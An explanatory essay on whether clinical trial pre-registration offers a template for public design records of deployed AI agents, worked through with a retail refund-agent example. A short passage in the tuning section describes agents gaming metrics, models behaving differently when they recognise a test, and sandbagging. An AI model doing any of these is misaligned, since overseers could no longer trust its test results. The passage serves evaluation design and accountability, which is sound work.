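# Whether clinical trial pre-registration offers a template for public design records of AI agents

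## Trial registration, AI agents and design records

Clinical trial registration means entering the design of a medical experiment in a public database, ideally before the first participant enrols. The entry names the treatment, the patients who may take part and the outcome that will decide whether the treatment worked. If the researchers later report a different outcome, or report nothing, anyone can check the entry and see the discrepancy. Leading medical journals have required registration for publication since 2005. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, now covers more than 500,000 studies (Bosworth, Chambers and colleagues, *ClinicalTrials.gov*).

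A similar record might be useful for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to send messages, run code or make payments with limited human involvement. Before deploying an agent, a company would publish what the agent is for, what it may do and how the company will judge it, and would log any later changes. Whether medicine offers a good template depends on what each part of the trial regime does, how well it works, and how closely an agent in daily use resembles a drug under test.

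### Unpublished trials and selective reporting

Trial registration addresses two problems. *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting* (Chan, 2008) traces both to people using the data to decide whether to publish a trial and, if they do, which results to include.

An unpublished trial does harm because doctors seldom rely on a single study. If five trials of a drug find a benefit and five find none, but only the first five are published, a doctor who reads every published trial will still get the wrong answer. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* cites estimates that as many as 15% to 50% of completed clinical studies are never published. Studies with disappointing results are more likely to go unpublished.

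Antidepressants are perhaps the best-documented case. A company that wants approval for a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, so the agency's files show what the journals leave out. Erick Turner and colleagues, in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), compared the FDA's files with the journals for 12 drugs tested on 12,564 patients. FDA reviewers had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published and only 3 were published as negative or questionable, according to Drug Store News' *NEJM report finds negative FDA reviews of antidepressants did not get published*. The other 11 were published in a way that, in the researchers' opinion, made them look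 positive. American Medical News (2008) noted that 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA's analysis found that 51% of all the trials were.

Selective reporting is harder to spot, since an article does appear. A trial usually measures many outcomes, such as symptoms at four and eight weeks, side effects and hospital visits. Suppose a trial of a worthless drug has 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a "significant" effect by luck. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results will therefore, more often than not, have a significant effect to report. Naming one primary endpoint in advance (the outcome on which the trial's main conclusion rests) reduces the chance of a false positive on the main outcome to 5%.

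An-Wen Chan and colleagues looked for such choices in Danish trials. *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004) took trials that the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995, and compared each protocol, the document that lays out a trial's aims and conduct, with the articles that followed. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* records that at least one primary outcome had been changed, dropped or added in 51 of the 82 trials, or 62%. Chance does not explain which outcomes get fully reported. A review cited in *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* found that the odds of full reporting were between 2.2 and 4.7 times higher for statistically significant outcomes than for the rest.

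Researchers can also change a trial's analysis while keeping the same outcome measure. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine that the FDA judged negative. They were published only in a single article, which pooled the two and handled dropouts with a method other than the primary one. The abstract reported the statistically significant pooled result, while the separate, non-significant results appeared on the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the primary results on file at the FDA, they found no significant effect, so pooling alone could not have produced the published result. Both trials have ClinicalTrials.gov numbers, but registration did not prevent the change of method, and an entry without an analysis plan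 would not have exposed it.

### How registration became a rule

*Registering transparency* (Fernández-González, 2023) reports that Thomas Chalmers raised the idea of a registry for all of medicine in a 1977 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Nine years later, John Simes showed why a registry mattered by comparing two analyses of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The analysis based only on published trials gave a different answer from the one based on registered trials. Simes called for an international registry in the same paper.

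The first US law on trial registration, passed in 1997, aimed more to help the public find out about trials than to check on researchers. It told the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, to build a public source of information on trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. ClinicalTrials.gov opened on February 29, 2000 with just over 4,000 studies, most of them the NIH's own. NLM Technical Bulletin's *Debut of ClinicalTrials.gov* (2000) presented it as a service for patients, families and health professionals who wanted information about trials.

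Attitudes changed when New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud in June 2004. He alleged that the company had withheld negative information about giving its antidepressant Paxil to children. Fernández-González quotes a 1998 internal company memo that called it "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not shown efficacy in one pediatric trial, Study 329. The 2001 article on that trial concluded that Paxil was effective and well tolerated in adolescents.

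Three months after the suit, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it at or before the start of enrolment. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after July 1, 2005, and researchers had until September 13 of that year to register trials already under way. ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration* justifies the rule partly by researchers' obligation to volunteers, who accept risk believing that the knowledge will help other people. It exempts early trials that only study toxicity or how the body processes a drug.

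Within a year the editors were complaining about the quality of the entries. In *Update on Trials Registration*, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) adopted a list of 20 required items that a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting had drawn up. They also noted that certain drug companies were entering "investigational drug" in the field for the drug's name, which filled the field without telling patients which drug was being tested.

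In 2007 Congress extended the law to more kinds of trial, required summary results, including adverse events, for certain trials, and set penalties that included the loss of NIH grants and fines of up to $10,000 a day (*History, Policies, and Laws*, the registry's own chronology). In October 2008 the World Medical Association added registration to the Declaration of Helsinki, its statement of ethical principles for research on people. The current text (*Declaration of Helsinki*, 2024) covers all medical research with human participants and requires registration before the first participant joins. US law allows registration up to 21 days after the first participant enrols, according to Bosworth and colleagues, so a trial can comply without registering prospectively.

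By then the registry served several purposes. The Institute of Medicine's *Content of a Clinical Trial Registry* (2006) lists four: helping patients find trials, giving doctors and patients the results, linking every trial that starts to a reported outcome, and doing so without revealing proprietary research. At the workshop behind that document, Marjorie Speers, who ran an accreditation body for research ethics programmes, objected that the debate had blurred these purposes. Her objection applies with some force to AI agents. A retailer using an AI agent has no patients to recruit, so the oldest reason for ClinicalTrials.gov, helping patients find trials, does not apply. The case for a public record must therefore rest mainly on linking what a company promised to what happened.

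### The four working parts

The trial regime relies on four parts. Registered endpoints are the outcomes researchers name in advance, with the time of measurement, such as blood pressure at 12 months. A locked analysis plan fixes, before anyone has seen the results, how statisticians will draw conclusions from the data, including how they will handle patients who drop out. A public registry, run by a body that does not profit from it, keeps the dated entry where anyone can search and read it for free. Deviation reporting means researchers declare where they departed from the plan, so readers can tell an honest correction from a convenient one.

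Registration protects people outside a company only if the endpoint is both public and specific, because they cannot check an endpoint that stays in the company's files or is described vaguely. Chan thought even a properly completed registry entry gave too little detail, because misreporting can be hard to detect without the full protocol.

Deviation reporting looked the least settled when the rules were new. At the Institute of Medicine's workshop, P. Pearl O'Rourke, who directed human research affairs at a Boston hospital group, pointed out that a trial keeps changing after it starts, as early findings prompt a redesign, investigators add amendments (dated, declared changes to the protocol), and patients suffer adverse events. She asked how a registry would capture all that. The Declaration of Helsinki partly answers this by forbidding any amendment without an ethics committee's approval,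 though this doesn't necessarily make the change public.

### What the age of the practice is worth

Clinical trial registration is an appealing model partly because it has lasted. The Lindy effect is an informal principle that the expected future life of an idea, technology or practice grows with its present age. For example, a show that has run for two years can be expected to run for another two. The principle does not apply to people or anything else that wears out.

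*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of extraterrestrial technology might persist, follows Iddo Eliazar in stating the principle as a proportion: expected remaining life equals a constant times current age. That holds when lifetimes follow a power law. Let T be the lifetime of a practice, t0 the shortest lifetime in play, and a a number greater than 1 that sets how quickly survival becomes unlikely. Then, for any age t of at least t0,

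P(T > t) = (t0/t)^a

For a practice that has already reached age t, the chance of reaching some later age s is (t/s)^a. Summing those chances over every later age, which means integrating from t to infinity, gives

expected remaining life at age t = t/(a − 1)

With a = 2, the average remaining life equals the present age. The editors' rule dates from 2005 and is 21 years old in 2026, so the formula would give it another 21 years, until 2047. This estimate depends heavily on a, which the history of registration does not establish. It would be ten and a half years with a = 3 and 42 years with a = 1.5. A few very long-lived rules also raise the average above the typical remaining life. At a = 2, half of all rules that reach the age of 21 would disappear within about nine more years.

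All of this is about how long a practice lasts, and the formula has no term for whether it works. A rule that nobody enforces can last a long time because it bothers nobody. Knowing when a rule began also doesn't settle much about how long it will last. Maine passed its own trial registration law in 2005, the year the editors' rule came into force, and repealed it in 2011. Finding out whether registration has made trial reports more honest requires comparing the reports.

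"Lindy-style" has no established use in the literature on trials and is best read as shorthand for "long tested". Trial registration was tested in medicine, and a registry of AI agents would be new. By the Lindy formula, the longer a practice has lasted, the longer it is likely to last, so a new registry would be expected to last only a short time.

### Agents and the records they would have

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for four properties in an agent: it can make consequential decisions without continuous user input, break a broad goal into steps, use tools to change its surroundings, and handle loosely worded instructions. Tools account for much of the concern because they let an agent cause harm directly, whereas harm from a chatbot often depends on a person acting on its output.

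Most agents have a developer, which builds the model or the agent, and a deployer, which uses it for a particular task. Sometimes one company is both. A design record is a dated public statement, filed before deployment, describing an agent's purpose, permissions, safeguards, measures of success and harm, and plan for changes.

A design record would be filed earlier than most of what the public can now read about AI systems. Developers publish a model card, a short standard description of a model and its test results, after they know how the tests came out. Outsiders compile the AI Agent Index after agents are released. Such documents can be accurate and useful, but their writers know the results when they choose what to include. Chan makes the same distinction in medicine. Companies prepare their submissions to regulators after analysing the data, so those submissions may be biased, whereas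 the results cannot influence a protocol written before them. A design record would have only part of this protection. The developer will have tested the agent before anyone deploys it, so the record can precede only the evidence from actual use.

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle 10,000 customer inquiries about orders each month, reply by email and pay refunds of up to $200. After three months, the retailer announces that the agent closed nine in ten cases within an hour. Without an earlier record, nobody outside the company can tell whether the retailer chose speed as its measure at the start or picked it later as the most flattering of a dozen, or whether the refund limit was $200 all along.

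The retailer's record opens with two entries:

| Entry | Text filed before deployment |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To resolve customers' questions and complaints about their orders, including requests for refunds, at a volume of about 10,000 cases a month. |
| Permissions | The agent may read the customer's messages and order history, reply to the customer by email, and pay refunds totalling no more than $200 per case without an employee's approval. Larger refunds go to an employee. |

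The words "per case" matter because a limit of $200 per refund would let the agent pay the same customer twice for one parcel. An entry that said only "small refunds" would be as vague as a trial registration that said only "investigational drug". With a limit per case, a reader can calculate the most the agent could pay in a month, which is 10,000 times $200, or $2 million. Actual refunds should come to far less, but the ceiling is part of the design, so the retailer can publish it before the agent answers any emails.

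Rolling out the refund agent would not count as a trial under the journal editors' rule. De Angelis and colleagues require at least one concurrent comparison group, and this retailer plans to switch the agent on for every customer who writes in.

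## What registration has changed in medicine

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Each trial cost more than $500,000 a year and had a main outcome related to cardiovascular disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on that outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

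Kaplan and Irvin suspected that researchers before 2000 had been freer to measure many outcomes and report whichever came out best. To see how much that freedom might matter, they checked the other outcomes measured in the 25 registered trials. In 12 of them, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary endpoint. If researchers could have made that measure the main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials might have counted as successes, close to the earlier rate. The comparison doesn't show whether researchers before 2000 actually switched outcomes this way.

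### Why the heart trials cannot isolate registration

Every trial published before 2000 was unregistered and every later one was registered, so the pattern could be due to any of the many other things that changed around that time.

Some rival explanations for the fall in the success rate fit the data badly. Beating an effective older drug is harder than beating a placebo, but the share of trials using a placebo barely changed, from 60% to 64%. More precise trials should have raised the success rate by making real benefits easier to detect. A move to tougher outcomes does not fully explain the fall either. Among the trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events, 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

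Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care kept improving, so patients in the comparison groups did better and a new treatment had less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could account for the trend. The NHLBI also became more involved in the research. Outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier trials, but the institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later ones. Effective new heart drugs may also have become scarcer. Kaplan and Irvin doubt this because regulators had already approved the treatments, but approval for one use is weak evidence that a drug works for another. One of the later trials, for example, tested the antibiotic azithromycin against heart disease.

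The timing of registration is also a problem, because Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry predated publication, a much looser test than registration before enrolment. Funding for 18 of the 25 registered trials had begun before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Two of the 25 published their results that year, so they cannot have been registered before their first patient enrolled. If those researchers stuck to their original outcomes, the reason may be the protocols they had agreed with the NHLBI more than the registry. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow causal conclusions.

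### How many trials researchers register, and when

Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois (2018), in *Registration of published randomized trials*, pooled 40 studies that had checked 8,773 published trials against the registries. They estimated that the share of trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Many of those entries came late. In the 24 studies that also checked dates, researchers had registered only about 20% of trials prospectively, although the estimate rose from 3% for trials published in 2009 to 21% for 2013. A late entry still makes a trial's existence public, but the researchers may have seen some of the data before they named the outcome.

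Newer figures are much higher and vary by field. Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, cite a rate of 58.6% in rheumatology, from a study that allowed entries up to 30 days late. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* reports that 249 of 362 gastroenterology trials published between 2017 and 2021 (69%) were registered prospectively. *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* (2023) gives 78.4% for a sample of Swiss trials, with about 9% never registered. These samples differ too much to yield a single current rate, but prospective registration has clearly become more common since 2013, though it is still far from universal.

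Blanco and colleagues followed 176 trials submitted to *The BMJ* between 2019 and 2021 without proper prospective registration. Researchers had registered 146 of them after enrolment began, with a median delay of 193 days. Journals eventually published 155 of the 176, nearly all outside *The BMJ*. Publishing these trials weakens the rule that trials must be registered before enrolment, but it helps research on the rule because the literature now includes trials registered before enrolment, after it began, and not at all.

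### Early and late registration compared

Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, compared trials that addressed the same medical question. The trials came from Cochrane reviews, which pool the trials of a treatment. The comparison used odds ratios, where a figure below 1 means that the treatment helped. In trials registered late or not at all, the odds ratio was on average 0.81 times the figure from prospectively registered trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.02, which just includes no difference. At that average, if prospectively registered trials gave an odds ratio of 0.80, the others would give about 0.65, making the treatment look better. The unregistered trials were also much smaller, with a median of 87 participants against 242 in prospectively registered trials, and trial size is often related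 to the size of the reported effect. A 2026 review of exercise after knee replacement, *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, also found smaller effects in prospectively registered trials.

Another approach is to look for results that only just count as significant. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if the treatment did nothing) is below 5%. Without manipulation, the number of results should not jump at that threshold. A jump suggests that researchers tried different analyses until one was significant (p-hacking), or that they left out results that narrowly missed.

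Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, looked for such a jump in 4,810 drug trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Sponsors had registered 3,604 of the trials by the start date and the other 1,206 later. In the trials registered late, primary outcomes were 54% more common just above the threshold for significance than just below it. The trials registered on time showed no detectable jump. Secondary outcomes, on which less money and prestige depend, showed no jump in either group, as one would expect if the incentive to succeed was the cause. The difference between late and on-time trials remained when Decker and Ottaviani allowed for each sponsor's general habits.

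This is better evidence than the heart trials provide, although it covers only the 9.5% of eligible trials that reported an exact p-value. Researchers who register early may also be more careful in ways that databases don't capture.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, examined psychiatric trials that compared exactly the same drugs but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. Oostrom concludes that publication bias is an important part of the explanation and that registration may be effective against it. However, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues mention an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys that compared p-values in medical journals before and after the journals began to require registration and found no change near the significance thresholds. Weak compliance could explain that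 result, since a rule that many researchers ignored would have little effect on the average article.

### Bare registration and detailed plans in economics

Few entries in medical registries include a detailed plan, so it is hard to separate the effect of registering a trial from the effect of having such a plan. Economics offers a cleaner comparison. The American Economic Association's registry collects basic information about each study, and about half of researchers also attach an optional pre-analysis plan, which sets out their hypotheses and how they will test them.

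In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), Brodeur, Cook and colleagues collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials in leading economics journals. Researchers had registered 83 of these studies before the trial ended, and 44 of the 83 had a pre-analysis plan. Registration by itself made no detectable difference to how likely results near the 5% threshold were to be statistically significant.

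The plans did seem to matter. Among results near the significance threshold in registered studies, the share that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower when the study had a plan. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how strongly journals favoured significant results. In studies registered without a plan, a significant result was 2.09 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one, compared with 1.38 times in studies with a plan.

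Many of the registry entries left researchers a lot of discretion. Some named an outcome only as "female empowerment" or "business practices". About a third of the results in registered articles concerned outcomes that the entry did not describe. Yet specific wording alone had no clear connection with p-hacking at the 5% threshold. A researcher who has promised to measure mathematics test scores can still choose which pupils to leave out and which statistical model to use, so a good plan covers those choices too.

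Brodeur and colleagues call the analysis of plans exploratory, and the difference did not appear at the looser 10% threshold. A bigger problem is that studies with a plan looked better than studies registered without one but did not differ reliably from unregistered studies. If plans restrain researchers, we would expect studies with plans to look better than both groups. Perhaps researchers who register without a plan are unusual, or the sample was too small.

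A bare registry entry appears to help in drug trials but not in economics, even though the medical entries were thin as well. Decker and Ottaviani note that ClinicalTrials.gov neither requires nor usually contains a full analysis plan. One plausible reason for the difference is that very few results decide whether a drug trial succeeded. The trials in their sample reported an average of 2.1 exact p-values for primary outcomes, whereas the economics articles had about 51 results of interest each. Naming the main outcome therefore removes much of the researchers' choice of which results to emphasize in a drug trial, but leaves most of it in an economics article.

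### Psychology and review before the data exist

Preregistration in psychology is usually more demanding than registration in medicine, because researchers post their hypotheses, design and analysis plan before collecting data. If a written plan were enough to change research, preregistered psychology studies should look different from those that weren't preregistered.

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on related topics from the same years. On average, 69% of the results in the preregistered studies were positive, meaning that they supported an effect, compared with 68% in the others. Effect sizes were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference was not statistically significant. More of the preregistered studies included a calculation of how many participants were needed (55%,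 compared with 23% of the others), and their median sample was larger (216 people, compared with 116).

Larger samples are a real gain, because a small study can easily miss a true effect. Detecting more true effects also produces more positive results, which could hide a benefit of preregistration, but van den Akker and colleagues allowed for sample size and still found no difference. The way they counted results is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the ordinary studies, they included nearly every result, major or minor, because they could not reliably tell which hypothesis mattered most. Most earlier estimates, which concentrated on a paper's main hypothesis, put the positive share in ordinary psychology between 79% and 96%. Including minor results may have lowered the share to 68% and concealed a gap.

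Registered reports go further than registration. *Registered reports in forensic science* describes a format in which researchers send a journal their theory, methods and analysis plan before they collect or look at any data. Reviewers can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the finished paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the approved method.

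Comparisons that include registered reports show much larger differences. Van den Akker and colleagues cite one by Scheel and colleagues in which 44% of registered reports had a positive result for the first hypothesis, against 96% of ordinary psychology papers. They also describe two comparisons that found fewer positive results in preregistered work, 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%, but both counted registered reports as preregistered. Van den Akker and colleagues excluded registered reports, which may be part of the reason they found no gap.

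Parapsychology provides an especially useful test because many scientists doubt that there is any effect to find. *Registered reports*, an analysis of an early version of the format, compares 25 papers that used it with 35 that did not. Many of the experiments concerned extrasensory perception or moving objects by thought. If none of the effects exist, about 5% of tests should still be significant by chance. The registered reports came close to that rate, at 8.4% (confidence interval 4.0% to 16.8%), compared with 28.4% for the other papers.

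Fewer positive results are an improvement only if the research is no worse. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* (Ellis, 2022) describes a comparison in which 353 reviewers rated 29 registered reports higher in quality than 57 standard papers. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* also cites this finding.

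However, researchers decide whether to use this format, and they may choose it for questions on which they expect no effect. Under the format, reviewers can also repair a weak design, the promise of publication removes much of the reason to hunt for a positive result, and editors check the finished paper against the plan. These comparisons can't separate the effects of these three changes.

### Thin and detailed records

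This evidence suggests that review before the data exist, combined with a promise to publish, helps most. A detailed plan probably helps too, but the psychology results give reason not to rely on it alone. A bare registry entry helps mainly when one named outcome decides whether the study succeeded. It also lets outsiders notice a switched outcome or a missing result, if they check. This ranking could easily change, because it compares different fields and measures, and none of the studies randomly assigned researchers to register.

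A company with an AI agent is in much the same position as the economists. Its software can log dozens of measures, and no regulator or journal has told the company which one counts. Suppose the retailer's record included only this promise: "We will judge the agent by how quickly it resolves cases." The figure of nine in ten cases closed within an hour would satisfy that promise, but the retailer would still have at least three choices about how to calculate it. It could start the clock when the customer's email arrives or when the agent opens it. It could
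 count a case that the customer reopens the next day as closed or not. It could include or exclude cases that the agent hands to an employee. Those three choices give eight versions of the figure, and the retailer could calculate them all and announce the best one without breaking its promise.

A detailed record would settle such choices in advance. Requiring detail may not be enough, though. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the connection between plans and credible results might not survive a mandate. Economists who attach a plan today do so voluntarily, and people who have to write one may produce something long and empty. A reviewer who can send the record back would make that harder. The refund agent's record therefore gains an entry modelled on registered reports:

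| Entry | Text filed before deployment |
|---|---|
| Prior review | A named reviewer who had no part in building, selling or buying the agent has read this record, including the measures and the plan for analysing them, before the agent handled any live case. We attach the reviewer's objections and our replies. We will publish the results whether or not they favour the agent. |

The promise in the last sentence is weaker than the one in a registered report, because the retailer is making a promise about its own bad news. In a registered report, the promise to publish comes from the journal, which has no stake in the result.

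## Registered endpoints: what an agent's record would promise to measure

The retailer has promised to publish its results whether or not they favour the refund agent, but it has not yet said which results those will be. In a trial, researchers do this by specifying a primary endpoint. Under CONSORT (2025), a widely used checklist for reporting randomized trials, researchers give four details about each outcome they chose in advance. They give the variable, such as systolic blood pressure; the form in which they analyse it, such as the change from each patient's starting value; the time point; and the method of summarising patients' results, such as a median or a proportion.

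Each detail removes a choice that researchers could otherwise make after seeing the data. A blood pressure drug might succeed if measured at three months and fail if measured at twelve. It might also lower the average by a few points without bringing many patients down to a healthy level.

The retailer's earlier promise to judge the agent "by how quickly it resolves cases" leaves all four details open. A complete version would be the proportion of cases correctly settled 14 days after the customer's first email. The variable is whether the agent settled the case correctly, the form is a yes or no on day 14, and the summary is a proportion of all cases, including those the agent hands to an employee. Waiting 14 days gives customers time to write back if a refund never arrives.

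Tests of language models need further details. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) lists the prompts, the text-generation settings, the rules for deciding which outputs are valid, and the choice of model. An invalid output for the refund agent might be a blank email, and the retailer should decide beforehand whether that counts as a failure.

The retailer should also specify which safeguards are on. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should test models both with and without safeguards, because the two results measure different things. If the retailer's payment software blocks any refund that would take a case over $200, the number of overpayments will be zero however often the agent tries to make one. Counting blocked attempts would show how much the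 retailer is relying on the block.

### Choosing among measures and versions

A trial that tests a worthless drug on 20 independent measures has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Anyone testing an agent can also vary the agent itself. Trying five sets of instructions on each of the 20 measures gives 100 results, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.4%. Real measures overlap, since a case closed within one hour also counts as closed within two, so the true chance would be lower. Readers can't judge how much lower unless they know what the company tried. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journals prompt reviewers to ask how many configurations researchers tested and whether they devised their robustness checks only after seeing the results.

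A stricter threshold for statistical significance also reduces false positives. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system and compare them with people without it. It recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which would cut the chance of at least one false positive among 20 independent measures from 64% to about 10%. A stricter threshold requires a larger trial, but naming one primary endpoint protects the main conclusion without increasing the trial's size.

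When an agent handles many cases, even a small difference in its results can be statistically significant. The refund agent will handle about 30,000 cases in three months. If about 90% of cases end well, and the retailer can compare them all with the same number of earlier cases, a difference of half a percentage point would be significant. The retailer therefore needs to state beforehand how large a difference would matter to customers.

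Harms need different treatment. If the retailer named a single harm, it could ignore all the others, and a stricter threshold would make real harms easier to dismiss as chance. A sensible record would name one primary endpoint for the benefit and a longer list of harms, and the retailer would publish the count for each.

### Tasks, people and comparisons

A drug trial usually tests one treatment for one condition, so researchers can at least debate what counts as success. A general agent might book flights for one user and repair spreadsheets for another, and its overall success rate depends on the mix. Suppose it succeeds on 95% of bookings and 60% of spreadsheets. Its success rate would be 88% for a user whose requests are four-fifths bookings and 67% for a user with the opposite mix. The developer could register an endpoint for every task, but that would bring back the problem of choosing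 among many results. Choosing an endpoint is much easier for a deployer with one narrow task, as with the refund agent.

The people who benefit from an agent may not be the people it harms. A patient who takes a drug usually gets both the relief and the side effects, so a trial can weigh them against each other in the same person. The refund agent saves the retailer wages and gives most customers a faster answer, but it may wrongly refuse a few. If it halves the average wait and wrongly refuses one more customer in every hundred, about 100 more people a month lose money they are owed. The retailer can't determine from statistics how many saved hours make up for that, so it should report wrong refusals separately.

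There is also no agreed comparison group for agents. Drug trials generally use a placebo or the standard treatment. The retailer could compare its agent with its employees, employees who use AI to draft replies, its old chatbot, or a rival agent, and the agent might do better than some of these and worse than others.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) faced a similar difficulty in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They think human experts are often the most informative comparison, and warn that comparing each model only with other recent models can hide a dangerous absolute level of ability. Human comparison groups also have a weakness, because people assigned to work without AI tools may use them anyway when the tools are freely available. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled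 Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends monitoring for this.

Because the retailer plans to switch the agent on for every customer, it can only compare the agent with its employees' earlier work. Any difference might be due to the season or a new product line. Leaving a random tenth of customers with employees would give a fairer comparison but would slow the launch.

### Benchmark scores as surrogate endpoints

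A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, usually because it is quicker to obtain. Blood pressure, for instance, can stand in for strokes. The substitution works only if a treatment that improves the surrogate also improves the real outcome. The best-known failure was found in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were linked to a higher risk of death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them, but patients who took the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo.

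A score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is a surrogate for how an AI system performs in use. The refund agent might answer 96% of 500 sample complaints correctly because each sample gives an order number and describes one problem. Real customers forget the number, complain about two parcels at once, or attach a photograph and write nothing. The score could be accurate and still be a poor guide to how the agent performs with those customers.

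Developers seldom state how their benchmarks relate to actual use. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues find that recent reports from some of the largest developers justify their choice of benchmarks mainly by popularity. The paper's own protocol for AI evaluations separates a project's purpose from its technical objectives. For the refund agent, the purpose would be to give customers what they are owed, and a technical objective might be a score on sample complaints. A reader who sees both can at least ask whether a high score would lead to customers getting the right refunds.

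Registration doesn't make a bad measure good. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* makes this point about predictive models, but suggests that registration may help researchers notice when a measure drifts from what they wanted to know. In medicine, researchers check a surrogate by seeing whether, across many trials, treatments that improved it also improved the real outcome. The same check for agents would require benchmark scores and results from live use for many agents, which design records could supply if enough deployers published both.

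### Tuning and test behaviour

An agent's developer can keep adjusting the agent until the published number improves, whereas publishing a drug's endpoint does not change the drug. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tested multiple versions of a model to do well on particular benchmarks.

There are many ways to do this with the refund agent. If the retailer measures only speed, the developer can raise the score by having the agent close cases early. If cases passed to employees aren't counted, the agent can pass on all the difficult ones. If the measure is the share of customers who received what they were owed, an agent that paid every claim would score 100%, so the definition of a correctly settled case has to exclude overpayments as well as underpayments.

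One defence is to publish the definition of the endpoint but keep the test cases secret. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, a system for presenting AI test results in a common format, mention a way to check that the evaluator has not edited a secret file. The evaluator publishes a hash, a short code computed from the file, and releases the file later so that anyone can recompute the code and compare. For research on language models, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes registering the experiment before the release of the model that will provide the final test, because a setup tuned to give a striking result on one model often fails to give it on the next. This second defence would help the retailer only when it changes models.

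An agent may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce emissions only during them. A language model might do something similar without being programmed to, if it picks up on cues such as a buyer named "Test Customer" and behaves more carefully than it would with a real customer. Reuel and colleagues ask evaluators to check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its results, and to look for sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance.

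Staged cases can miss problems, so live cases make a better primary endpoint. But live cases provide evidence only after the agent has dealt with real customers, and some of its mistakes may be impossible to undo.

### How many clean cases rule out a rare harm

Suppose the refund agent handles its first 10,000 cases without a serious error, such as paying a refund to the wrong person. Let p be the chance of a serious error in any one case, and n the number of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

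(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If an agent handles 10,000 cases in its first month without a serious error, the upper bound on its serious error rate is about 3 in 10,000, so it could still average three serious errors a month.

To rule out a serious-error rate above 1 in 100,000, the retailer would need about 300,000 cases without a serious error, or 30 months at its expected volume. A single error would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 in 100,000. The retailer would then need about 474,000 cases in total with no second error, which would take nearly four years. Even an agent with a true error rate of one in a million would have a 26% chance of making at least one serious error in 300,000 cases and so missing the target.

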